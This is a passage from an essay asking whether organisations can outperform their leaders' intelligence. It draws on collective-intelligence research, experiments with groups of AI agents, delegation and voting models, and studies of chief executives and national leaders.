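### The pooled analysis and later tests

In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and three colleagues replied to the critics by pooling 22 samples, with more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance, both almost the same as in 2010. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how members collaborated was about twice as important as their individual skill for predicting c.

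With so many groups, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the factor. But as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out, the pooled analysis covered only the team's own studies, about half of them published, and left out other researchers' published work. The analysis is strong evidence for a general factor in one set of tasks, but weaker evidence that a different set would produce one. The comparison between collaboration and skill treats them as predictors, and may exaggerate the effect of collaboration because people share work more smoothly when it is going well.

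The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of earlier experiments by Graf-Drasch and co-authors. A single factor appeared across well-structured tasks, which have one correct solution and a clear way to reach it. On ambiguous tasks, groups seemed to have several separate abilities. If that is right, a company's record in engineering may be a poor predictor of how well it will choose a strategy.

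In a 2024 experiment, Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave five tests to 29 groups of students and also found more than one factor. A model with separate factors for solving unfamiliar problems and for acquired knowledge fitted the results better than a single-factor model, though neither fitted well. None of the main predictors from 2010 was statistically significant. However, the members' average score on the emotions test correlated with the group's total score at 0.27, close to the original 0.26. With 29 groups, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so the lack of significance does little to refute the earlier finding. Groups with less equal turn-taking scored slightly higher, the opposite of the 2010 result.

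The original team has since reanalysed the 22 samples and found support for a hierarchy with three factors, which it identifies as collective memory, attention and reasoning (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*).

### Better groups and groups that beat their members

The c factor compares groups with other groups, so this research doesn't settle whether a group can outperform its members. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* separates research on c from research on synergy, although both are called "collective intelligence". *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term only when a group outperforms its best member.

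A correlation between members' ability and group performance does not show whether a group can outperform its best member. If every group scored exactly 20 points more than its most able member would alone, the correlation between the best member's ability and the group's performance would be 1. It would also be 1 if every group scored 20 points less. So even if Bates and Gupta are entirely right, they have shown that better members make better groups, but not that a group cannot outperform its best member. The low correlations found in 2010 do not show that groups do outperform their best members either, because groups might waste so much of their members' ability that differences in it hardly affect performance.

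Groups could also be generally capable without a general factor. If every group did every task very well and their scores differed only by luck, scores on different tasks would not correlate and no factor would appear.

Blanchard and colleagues come closer to testing the best-member limit directly. They had 105 pairs of students take five tests alone and together. The pairs beat their members' average on every test. We can estimate the better member's score from the spread of the individual scores, because the researchers paired people at random.

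| Test | Average member alone | Better member alone (estimate) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number problems with a tempting wrong answer | 48% | 66% | 70% |
| Choosing a product that meets a customer's rules | 58% | 73% | 74% |
| Visual pattern puzzles | 69% | 81% | 80% |
| Diagnosing patients from memorised symptoms | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 80% | 75% |

On the first three tests, the pairs did about as well as their better member. They did far better than that member on the diagnoses, where two people could remember more symptoms than one, although practice may have helped too. They did worse on geography, perhaps because someone who knows which state has more people cannot prove it to a partner who disagrees. The estimates are rough, and the pairs had an advantage on the number, product and geography questions because both members had already answered them alone.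 These results are still better evidence about the best-member limit than any correlation with c.

Pooling answers without discussion can have a similar effect. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kosinski and colleagues had people solve pattern puzzles separately, then took the most common answer in randomly chosen groups. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and groups of twelve scored the equivalent of 145. If the individual scores had the usual standard deviation of 15, the best person in each group of twelve would have averaged about 146, so the vote did roughly as well as the best member without anyone having to know who that was.

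### From the laboratory to a ministry

Most of these experiments put two to six people, often strangers, together for an hour or two to work on tasks the researchers had chosen. The groups had no departments, hardly any records and no time to learn from their mistakes. A ministry of 10,000 people has departments, records and time to learn, and its staff rely on files and procedures from colleagues who retired years ago. Equal turns in conversation may help a group of three, but 10,000 people cannot all take turns. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how much the ability of a ministry's staff matters, whichever side is right about small groups.

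Some studies come closer to ordinary work. In one that Rowe and colleagues include, 59 teams of business students took repeated exams over six weeks. A team's c score correlated at 0.29 with how quickly its results improved, while its members' average intelligence made almost no difference. Rowe, Hattie and Munro obtained marks for group assignments from 30 of their students, and these correlated at 0.40 with the students' own IQ. Both results concern small teams of students, and they differ on whether members' intelligence matters.

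Comparing real organisations would not easily settle the question, because firms with more able staff often also have more money and better procedures. To separate these influences, a researcher would have to put the same people into different structures, and different people into the same structure, many times. This is feasible with small groups of students solving puzzles, but hardly with a government ministry.

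## What do groups of AI systems show about members and structure?

Researchers can run this kind of experiment on groups of AI agents. An agent is a language model with instructions, often some tools such as web search, and a way to send messages to other agents. An experimenter can replace all the members with a more capable model while keeping the structure, or change the structure while keeping the members. Agents don't have to remember earlier attempts, so the same group can face the same problem many times under different rules. The number of tokens the agents use is a fairly good measure of how much work they do.

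### Clue cards

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares better structure with a more capable model. One puzzle has twelve possible answers. Each of its sixteen cards gives a clue, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. Several workers each receive a few cards, too few to find the answer alone, and copy their clues into a standard form. A check compares each copy with the original card, and the correct copies go into a shared table. A final agent reads the table and answers.

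Five calls to an 8-billion-parameter model organised in this way scored 58 percentage points higher than five calls to a 70-billion-parameter model without the routing or checking. The small model was always right when the workers' cards covered the whole pack, so the large one was apparently right about 42% of the time. Han used 50 versions of the puzzle, which puts the true gap between about 44 and 72 points.

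Han also varied how much of the pack the workers received:

| Cards handed out | Decisive clues that reached the table | Tables that left only one possible answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two each to three workers | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Four each to three workers | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Four each to four workers, with no repeats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two cards per worker, the final agent could only guess. Its 26% success rate is about what one would expect from guessing among the four or so answers that the clues had not ruled out, compared with 8% for a blind guess among all twelve. Because the clues overlapped, the group could lose a quarter of the decisive ones and still nearly always succeed.

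The large model lost partly because of how the puzzle was designed, since no model can reason from a clue it never receives. The result therefore doesn't measure how often real organisations fail in this way. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a decision can only be as good as the decider, because the model that was worse at reasoning regularly made better decisions.

In another test, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting, debating and asking again did not help, because nearly everything the agents read contained the error. The small model with a rule for checking each report against the underlying record beat the large model by 68 points.

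### Breaking the signal

A group might do better simply because it goes through more steps. To rule this out, Han kept the steps but made the information they relied on worthless. For example, one structure sent evidence to agents according to their credentials, and in the control the credentials no longer showed who knew what. Han credited the structure only with the difference:

effect of the structure = gain with a valid signal − gain with a broken signal

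If a structure adds 40 points with real credentials and 35 with meaningless ones, the credentials account for only 5.

How good a check was also mattered more than whether there was one. Han inserted a report that had the correct format but reversed the meaning of its clue. A format check missed the error, but a check against the original card caught it and raised accuracy by 50 points, to roughly the level the group reached without the false report. A rule for keeping a shared record up to date helped much less, adding 15 points with two models and 30 with a third. Only the 30-point gain was clearly more than chance.

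Han also simulated reporters who could gain by lying. Inspecting 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, whereas giving the reporters more accurate information raised it only to 40%. Even severe punishment did not help if inspectors could not recognise a false report. These reporters were simple programs, but when Han gave language models the same incentive to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

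A capable enough model can also make some of the structure unnecessary. Han gave three stronger models the raw records and left them to work out which record was current, whose expertise counted and which reports to trust. Valid rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only ten puzzles of each kind, the exact ranking may not replicate. The same is plausible for people. A brilliant minister may not need an office to sort and summarise reports, provided the reports arrive and one person has time to read them.

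### The same agents in different structures

A group of agents often beats a single agent just by doing more work. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each group with as many separate agents as can run on the same number of tokens. In its hardest test, the group has to answer more questions correctly than the separate agents do, even when a question counts for them if any one of them gets it right. A group that passes must have correctly answered some questions that all the separate agents missed. The test therefore addresses Tindale and Larson's objection that a group can outscore its best member without answering anything that all its members had missed.

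Each group below consists of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B. The last column varies within a task because some structures used more tokens than others.

| Task | Structure | Group right | At least one separate agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions that every agent sees in full | Two rounds of debate | 90% | 95% |
| Decisions with the facts split between agents | Two rounds of debate | 69% | 70% |
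| Decisions with the facts split between agents | Each agent forwards its facts | 96% | 65% |
| Questions about more documents than one agent can read | Agents organise themselves | 20% | 17% |
| Questions about more documents than one agent can read | Three agents divide the reading and a fourth combines their findings | 93% | 17% |

When every agent saw the whole question, debate did not reliably beat even one agent working alone. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and no agent had information that the others lacked.

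The decisions with split facts are an AI version of the hidden-profile experiments on people. Agents in a debate passed on conclusions they had drawn from partial facts, and other agents adopted those conclusions instead of asking for the facts. Forwarding only the facts avoided this problem. This even worked better than a shared record with comments, because a persuasive comment could mislead an agent that had every fact.

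However, a single agent with all the facts and the same number of tokens was right 94% of the time, almost as often as the well-structured group, at 96%. Good structure helped by bringing the agents' knowledge together, and there was little sign that four agents reasoned better than one well-informed agent.

The document task is closer to what a large organisation faces, since no member could have read everything. Agents left to organise themselves opened many of the same documents. Dividing up the reading raised accuracy from 20% to 93% with the same members and slightly fewer tokens. A group's poor performance can therefore be weak evidence about its members' ability.

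### Work that divides and work that does not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct contact between agents. The researchers tried these designs with nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, and gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget.

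The groups did best at financial analysis. A single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a group with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study news and regulation while a second studied company filings and a third studied the effects on operations.

Every kind of group tested did worse than a single agent at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. The single agent succeeded 57% of the time, the best group 35% and the worst 17%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. In a group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work. The agents' messages also used tokens that a single agent would have used for planning.

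Averaged over all the tasks, working in a group made almost no difference to performance (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues predicted 36.0% of the variation in performance from the model's ability and the number of tools and agents. Adding detailed measures of coordination raised this only to 37.3%. Structure can matter a lot for a particular task and still predict little on average, because the same structure helps with one task and harms another.

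A fixed budget is fair to the single agent, but organisations usually grow by adding labour. *Agensh* (2026) describes an experiment that instead gave agents a fixed six hours to reproduce complex software. On average, one agent's work passed 19.3% of the tests, 32 agents' work passed 26.5% and 128 agents' work passed 28.8%. Up to 128 times as much labour therefore raised the pass rate by about half. On one of the programs, 1,024 agents scored 4 points higher than 128. Extra agents still helped at that size, but with steeply diminishing returns, as in software teams of people.

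Groups also seem to gain less when a single agent is already good. Kim and colleagues find that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. They call this their most robust finding, but their own checks make it look less secure. The term for shrinking gains in their statistical model is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The main result that remains significant is that groups do better at tasks that single agents also do well. On office tasks, a single agent's success rate was 63%, well above the supposed turning point, yet agents that debated did slightly better.

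Newer models fit the pattern better. On a web-research test, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%. In the best group design for each model, they scored 48%, 50% and 48% respectively. Picking the best of four designs after seeing the results slightly inflates the group scores, but structure apparently made up for most of the difference between the members.

The researchers also mixed strong and weak models from the same company. A weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers in all three comparisons, by 21% to 19%, 42% to 37% and 23% to 18%. Any one of these differences could be chance, but together they suggest that the workers' ability mattered at least as much as the coordinator's. However, dividing up a web search requires less judgement than a chief executive needs to choose a strategy.

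### Can the members build the structure themselves?

In most of these experiments, a person designed the structure. In experiments by He and colleagues, agents could also build their own. The facts were split among four agents, each of which could read only one message but could give its right to read to another agent. In about a third of the attempts, one agent collected enough of these rights to read every fact and became a hub. Allowing such transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%, and letting the agents agree on roles beforehand raised it to 82%. A hub that the researchers designed reached 86% at about half the cost, because the self-organised agents spent roughly two thirds of their tokens negotiating and waiting.

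Only one of the six models tested readily formed hubs. A much larger model from another company seldom did. Building a structure therefore takes an ability that members may lack even if they are good at other things. Using a structure may also take such an ability. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) simulated a company in which stronger models spread work across most of the roles, while weaker models, given the same roles, left much of it to a few.

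Members can also become better at working together without becoming more able individually. In one study, He and colleagues trained a small model on messages from its own group's debates, keeping only those that passed an automatic check, such as whether an agent had reported all its private facts. In one version of the experiment, the trained agents were no more accurate alone than before, but the group's accuracy rose by 18 points.

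Groups that discuss freely often waste their best member's knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues had teams of four AI agents rank fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. One agent in each team had received the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. The teams' errors were 79% larger than that agent's when it worked alone, and telling the team who the expert was did not help. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite. In the AI teams, the other agents kept proposing compromises, such as putting an item halfway between the expert's position and their own, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also meant that an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

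The same teams of equals did better on standard test questions than the study's headline figures suggest. The reported shortfall of 6% to 41% is relative to a hypothetical team that always picks a member with the right answer. The teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five tests and about ten points below it on the fifth, which covered mathematics. When the researchers told the teams which agent had the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers could identify that agent only because they already had the answers.

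At the other extreme, MoltBook is a social network with more than two million AI agents and hardly any structure. Li and colleagues posted 2,158 very difficult questions there. Two of the models that commonly run these agents answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions correctly on their own. Discussions on the network answered only 0.14% correctly, mainly because 98.4% of the questions got no comments. Even on the 35 questions that got comments, the discussions were right less often than either model alone.

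Li and colleagues also posted 103 simple arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments. Agents ignored 93 of them, but eleven of the twelve attempts at the other ten were correct, so the agents were evidently able to combine what others had written. MoltBook is a poor model of a company because its agents had no shared goal and no duty to reply, but it does show that a vast number of capable members can achieve little when nobody has the job of answering.

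### What carries over to people

Some of these results should also hold for people, because they depend little on what the members are. A chief executive cannot use a fact that never reaches them, and neither could Han's large model. The experiments may also help explain why human committees overlook facts that only one member knows. In the simulated societies of *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), agents chose the best candidate only about 12% of the time when they had to bring out such facts through discussion. The agents had no careers to protect, so career worries are probably not the whole explanation in people either, although models trained on human writing may imitate human habits.

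The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to human groups. Copies of one model share more of their errors than colleagues with different training and experience usually do, so a human group may gain more from voting and debate. However, the teams that Pappu and colleagues studied had trouble using their members' knowledge even when the members were different models.

In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) says that groups of AI agents only partly resemble human organisations. Agents have no status, trust or employment, and an experimenter can copy or reset them. They also lose details when they hand work over and tend to treat a short summary as authoritative. In Liu's simulations and trials, structures that imitated human teams often did worse than structures in which agents worked from a shared record. A structure that works well for agents may therefore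 work badly for people, and vice versa.

Careers limit firm size in Imas, Koh and Legg's model, but AI agents don't have them, and this matters most for honesty. The language models in Han's test never lied, so a group of agents may not need some of the audits that a company needs. People also get tired. A clerk who has checked five thousand forms will probably miss more errors in the next thousand, so a layer of checking that takes an AI group a few seconds may be slow and unreliable in an office.

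The designers of these experiments had another advantage over managers, because they knew from the start which facts were decisive and who held them. That made it fairly easy to design a good route for information. A ministry has to decide who reports to whom years before it knows which facts will matter, though its staff can partly make up for bad guesses by calling people outside their reporting lines.

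## Can an organisation act on an idea that its leaders cannot judge?

In Han's clue-card puzzle, a weak final agent decided well because the facts in front of it allowed only one answer. Leaders often face a harder problem, because they cannot tell whether a proposal is any good even when they have all the facts that anyone has. Miles's argument for the leader limit, that a great idea is useless unless the people at the top recognise it, is about such cases.

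Miles's example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked so odd that a commentator took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose it about once in 10,000 times, yet it contributed greatly to AlphaGo's win. According to Miles, a company of Go players would never make such a move. Even if somebody suggested it, he says, the others would almost certainly reject it.

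Miles accepts that judging an idea is usually easier than having it. He could not design a rocket, but he can tell that one has failed if it explodes. Testing a design by launching a rocket is expensive, though, and finding a fault in the blueprints takes much the same skill as drawing good ones. Where there is no cheap test, leaders need to be nearly as able as the people whose proposals they judge.

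However, a company did play move 37. DeepMind's managers could not have judged it, and neither could the employee who placed the stone on the board. Instead of judging each move, they relied on AlphaGo's record, which included wins against strong opponents such as the European champion. Miles leaves AI systems aside, so the fair question is whether people can do anything similar without them. People can also rely on one another's records.

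### Judging by results

AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from millions of games it played against itself. A company with enough staff could test a surprising move in much the same way. Suppose the move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need about 1,600 games from the surprising move and 1,600 from the usual one. If 6,400 employees played them all at once, at ten minutes a game, the company would have its answer well within the two hours each player had for the real game. Nobody would have to understand why the move was good. But the test could fail if the move works only with a clever follow-up that hurried players would miss.

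Companies do run tests like this, and Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke described one in 2017. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a small change to how the company's search engine, Bing, displayed ad headlines. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited for more than six months until an engineer noticed how little code it needed and tried it on some of Bing's users. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

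The managers had seen the idea and failed to recognise its value, which is the situation Miles describes, but the company still acted on it, partly because an engineer could start a test without first convincing them. One such case might be luck, but Kohavi and Thomke also reported that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tests help, a third make no difference and a third do harm. Somebody had thought each of these ideas worth building, so the tests regularly correct the staff's judgement.

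Drug companies rely on tests even more. Suppose one candidate drug in ten works, and a trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. Of 1,000 candidates, 80 effective drugs and 45 ineffective ones pass, so 64% of the drugs that pass are effective. After a second trial, 64 effective drugs and about two ineffective ones remain, so 97% are effective. A chief executive who knew no pharmacology could run this process. The company's pharmacologists had picked all 1,000 candidates as promising, and 90% of them did not work. That is close to the real failure rate of drugs that enter human trials.

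Proofs are better still, because someone who could never have found a proof can often check it line by line, or have a computer do so.

Leaders still have to decide what the test measures, just as the designer of Ashby's chess machine has to specify what counts as winning, and they can get it wrong. A newspaper that tests headlines by counting clicks will get very good at attracting clicks, whether or not its readers end up better informed. Other decisions cannot be tested at all. A company cannot try a merger on half of its business and compare the halves a year later. Many board decisions are of this second kind, so the recognition argument still largely applies to them.

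### Leaving the decision to others

A leader who cannot judge an idea can leave the decision to somebody who can. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm that does this routinely. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who know how to solve rarer or harder ones. The specialists can also pass on problems they cannot solve. This saves a great deal of training because only a few people need to learn to solve rare problems.

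Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them, and a manager needs a tenth of a day to deal with each problem that comes up from below. The number of workers one manager can support is:

workers per manager = 1 ÷ (time per question × share of problems passed up)

One manager can therefore help 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50, workers. If the manager can solve all but the rarest 1% of problems, the team of 51 solves 49.5 problems a day. Working separately with only the workers' training, 51 people would solve 40.8. If a worker's training takes one year and the manager's takes ten, the team needs 60 years of training, whereas training everyone to the manager's level would take 510.

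In this firm, 40 of the 50 daily decisions never reach the manager, so the manager's knowledge does not limit them. Exceptional problems do reach the manager, and they go unsolved if neither the manager nor anyone further up can solve them. The model therefore contradicts the leader limit for most of what a firm does, but partly supports it for the unusual decisions that Miles had in mind. Unlike the manager in the model, a real chief executive can also pass a difficult problem back down, for example by giving a patent dispute to a lawyer who knows far more about patents.

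*The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, by Garicano and Hubbard, fitted a later version of the model to data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers. It estimated that dividing problems by difficulty in this way raises the profession's output by at least 30%. The figure depends on the model being roughly right, because the study did not include an experiment in which law firms were reorganised.

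The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A mechanic knows because the engine still won't start. But a loan officer who misjudges a borrower thinks the problem is solved, so the manager hears about it only when the payments stop.

Someone also has to choose the people who decide, and a leader who cannot judge ideas may be no better at judging experts. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. Suppose a good appointer picks a capable manager 80% of the time, a bad one 40% of the time, and half of all appointers are good. If one person fills all 100 posts, the firm will have about 80 capable managers in periods when the appointer is good and about 40 when the appointer is bad. If 100 different people each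 fill one post, it will nearly always have between 50 and 70. Leaders who delegate decisions but make all the appointments still influence those decisions, and delegating may make their influence last longer, since the people they appoint often stay after the leaders have left.

### Combining fallible judges

When nobody can judge reliably, an organisation can still combine several unreliable judgements. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to do this. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the lower level and then the upper level approve it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees to the comparison.

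Suppose each judge accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges both accept a good project with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and at least one of them accepts it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. If each judge accepts a project with probability p, at least two out of three accept it with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same formula as for three unreliable components.

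| Who has to approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two judges | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two judges | 96% | 51% |
| At least two of three judges | 90% | 22% |

Adding a second judge reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. A majority vote of three judges makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than any one of them. If the three judges are the company's directors, the company chooses better than any director would alone, as Condorcet's theorem also implies. This contradicts the literal form of the leader limit, although each director must still be right more often than not.

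The best rule depends on how much a good project earns. Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposals are good and that each bad project loses 1 million. If a good project earns 3 million, requiring both judges to agree brings in 11.1 million, following the majority of three brings in 7.4 million, and accepting whatever either judge likes loses 17.1 million. If a good project earns 50 million, as the occasional start-up does for its investors, accepting whatever either judge likes brings in the most, at 434 million, compared with 429 million for the majority of three and 312 million for requiring both. An organisation can therefore improve its decisions by changing who has to agree, without replacing anybody.

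Committees do worst with ideas like move 37, which can be excellent and still look bad to nearly everyone who knows the field. The figures above assume that judges usually like good projects. If each judge instead has only a 10% chance of accepting such an idea, a majority of three accepts it 2.8% of the time, and the chance shrinks as more judges have to agree. If any one of twenty people could approve it alone, the chance would be 88%.

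Twelve publishers are said to have rejected the first Harry Potter book before Bloomsbury accepted it. No editor had to be especially perceptive, because the author could keep trying until one said yes. A single company could hardly work like this. If it had twenty judges who each independently accepted 30% of bad projects, and it took on every project that at least one of them accepted, it would take on almost every bad project. Competing firms can work this way collectively because each bears the losses from its own mistakes. A market may therefore act on ideas that most business leaders cannot recognise, even if most of the companies in it cannot.

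A large committee of independent judges can be very accurate on ordinary projects. Eleven judges deciding by majority would accept 99% of good projects and 8% of bad ones, but all eleven would have to read every proposal. Sah (1991) makes this point about Moore and Shannon's proof that enough unreliable relays can form a reliable circuit, noting that complete reliability takes infinitely many components, "which, to an economist, implies an infinite cost". Judges who went to the same business school also share some of their mistakes, so the eleventh probably adds much less accuracy than an independent judge would.

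### Can one person control a large organisation?

All these methods still depend partly on leaders, since somebody has to choose the measure, the experts or the voting rule. Hillis's view that no individual can control a large organisation would be a more radical answer to the leader limit. He bases it on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states something can be in.

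Suppose nine different faults can occur in a factory, the manager has three possible responses, and any given response leads to a different result for each fault. The manager then cannot keep the factory to fewer than three different results. If there were only two, at least five faults would have to end in the same result. With three responses for five faults, at least two of those faults would get the same response, and they would then have different results after all. More generally:

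number of results ≥ number of possible disturbances ÷ number of possible responses

The manager would need nine responses to get the same result whatever goes wrong. Ashby summed this up by saying that only variety can destroy variety.

In Hillis's version, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. A corporation can be in vastly more states than one person can respond to, so he concludes that no individual can control it. He adds that heads of state constantly complain about people who imagine they can simply solve a problem.

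This is stronger than what Ashby proved. A thermostat has two states, on and off, and can keep a room at a steady temperature although the air in the room can be in countless states. Only disturbances that affect the result count, and the thermostat's result is a single number. A chief executive can probably keep the company's debt below a certain level, because relatively few things affect the debt and many of them call for the same response. The same person could not make sure that every customer gets good advice. Leaders can also add to their variety by appointing inspectors and auditors, who respond to disturbances on their behalf.

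The law is better evidence about what an organisation loses by centralising. If one person makes every decision and can give ten different instructions, the organisation has only ten responses, however clever its staff are. If a hundred branch managers each choose among the ten for their own branch, the branches can respond in 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Hillis notes that technology can take this freedom away. An employee could once ignore a company policy that made no sense in a particular case, but the policy is now often built into the software, and the employee cannot override it even to help a customer.

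But an organisation can be hard to control without being intelligent, as can a crowd running from a fire. Hillis's example is Facebook, where conspiracy-theory groups flourished. He says that neither Mark Zuckerberg nor anybody else at the company decided this, and that it emerged from the business model. The leaders did not intend this outcome, but they could have thought of it, and it was hardly a clever solution to anything. An organisation escapes the leader limit only if it chooses better than its leaders would, and requisite variety gives no reason to expect that.

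### How clever are chief executives?

If leaders' intelligence strictly limited that of their organisations, large companies would need exceptionally intelligent leaders, and firms with cleverer leaders would tend to do better. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses unusually good data on both points. Sweden used to test almost all young men for military service at 18. The researchers matched the results of 1.3 million men with later records of their jobs, including about 26,000 who ran companies between 2004 and 2010.

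The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of the men in cognitive ability. On the usual IQ scale, that is about 114. He did better on the military psychologists' ratings of qualities such as persistence and emotional stability, where he was above 92%, and he was also taller than 74%. On a combination of all three, he was above 95%. (The study covers only men, because women did not have to take the tests.)

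These scores are good but not rare. In a company of 10,000 people with the same spread of ability as the male population, about 1,700 would outscore the median chief executive on the cognitive test. Leaders of large companies scored slightly lower on it than engineers, doctors and lawyers. If a company could be no more intelligent than its leader, as measured by this test, many large Swedish companies would be no more intelligent than one of their own engineers. But Miles's argument is about how well somebody judges a business plan after thirty years in an industry, which the test does not measure.

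Adams and colleagues also looked at executives who had moved between companies, to see which differences in policy and performance followed them. The three traits explained only 2% to 3% of those differences. Companies with cleverer executives tended to have slightly lower profits, possibly because companies in trouble look harder for a good leader. This is evidence against the leader limit, since we would expect a stronger relationship if leaders' general intelligence were the main thing holding companies back. But the evidence is weak, because the executives all scored fairly well and luck affects profits a great deal.

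### What happens when the leader is absent

Leaders may matter for reasons that no test at 18 can detect. Their influence is hard to measure directly because successful companies can attract better leaders and failing ones can dismiss theirs. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, got round this by studying Danish chief executives who went into hospital. This let them compare each company under the same leader in years when the leader was ill and years when he or she was not.

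According to INSEAD, the study covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's hospital stay of five to seven days cut profitability by 7% in the year of the illness. Stays of ten days or more cut the return on assets by a full percentage point. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reported that firms earned about 9.4% on their assets on average, so one point is roughly a tenth of a typical firm's profit. Ten days is about 4% of a working year, though people often need weeks to recover after they leave hospital. Illness among other senior managers did much less damage.

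So the heads of these firms clearly matter, but the results do not show that their intelligence limits the firm's. A small firm also loses money if its only electrician is in hospital. Work may stop because nobody else can sign a contract or settle an argument between departments. Losses were larger in firms that concentrated power at the top, as one would expect if the damage depends on how many decisions have to wait for one person. The average firm in the 2012 version had sales of only about $25 million a year, and a company a thousand times larger may manage much better without its leader for a fortnight.

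Other studies find smaller effects. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) covers all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022 and compares real changes of chief executive with imaginary ones, at randomly chosen dates, in firms that kept the same leader. The comparison is needed because a chief executive who serves for three good years may only have been lucky. After allowing for such luck, a better chief executive raises a firm's performance by 3% and a worse one lowers it by 2%. But the study treats strategic decisions as the owners' responsibility and credits the chief executive only with operations, so it is weak evidence about the kind of judgement Miles had in mind. *Leadership or luck?* (2021) uses another test based on chance and finds little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance.

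### Presidents and dictators

The same problem arises with countries, since economic growth affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) therefore studies leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader.

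Growth rose after some of these deaths and fell after others. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, a very large effect. It was strongest in autocracies, where little restrains the leader. They found no clear effect in democracies, but only 22 of the deaths occurred there, too few to rule out a moderate one. *Leadership or luck?* also finds that political leaders matter, particularly outside democracies.

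If this is right, how much a leader's judgement limits a state depends on the state's structure. An autocrat who believes in a bad farming policy can impose it on the whole country. A prime minister with the same belief has to get it past a cabinet, a parliament and perhaps a court, much as a project in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy needs several approvals. These checks would also stop some good policies, so democracies would have fewer extremely good leaders as well as fewer disastrous ones.

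*Leader Value Added* casts some doubt on this. It estimates the contribution of individual national leaders and finds that few have a statistically significant effect, and that significant effects are no more common outside democracies. The first finding is compatible with Jones and Olken's. If a country's annual growth varies by five points for other reasons, its average over a leader's eight years in office still has a typical error of about 1.8 points, larger than the 1.5-point effect one would be trying to detect. Leaders could therefore matter a lot even if nobody can tell which ones were good. The second finding is harder to reconcile with the claim about autocracies, for which the evidence is only suggestive.

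### Betting on the company's own plans

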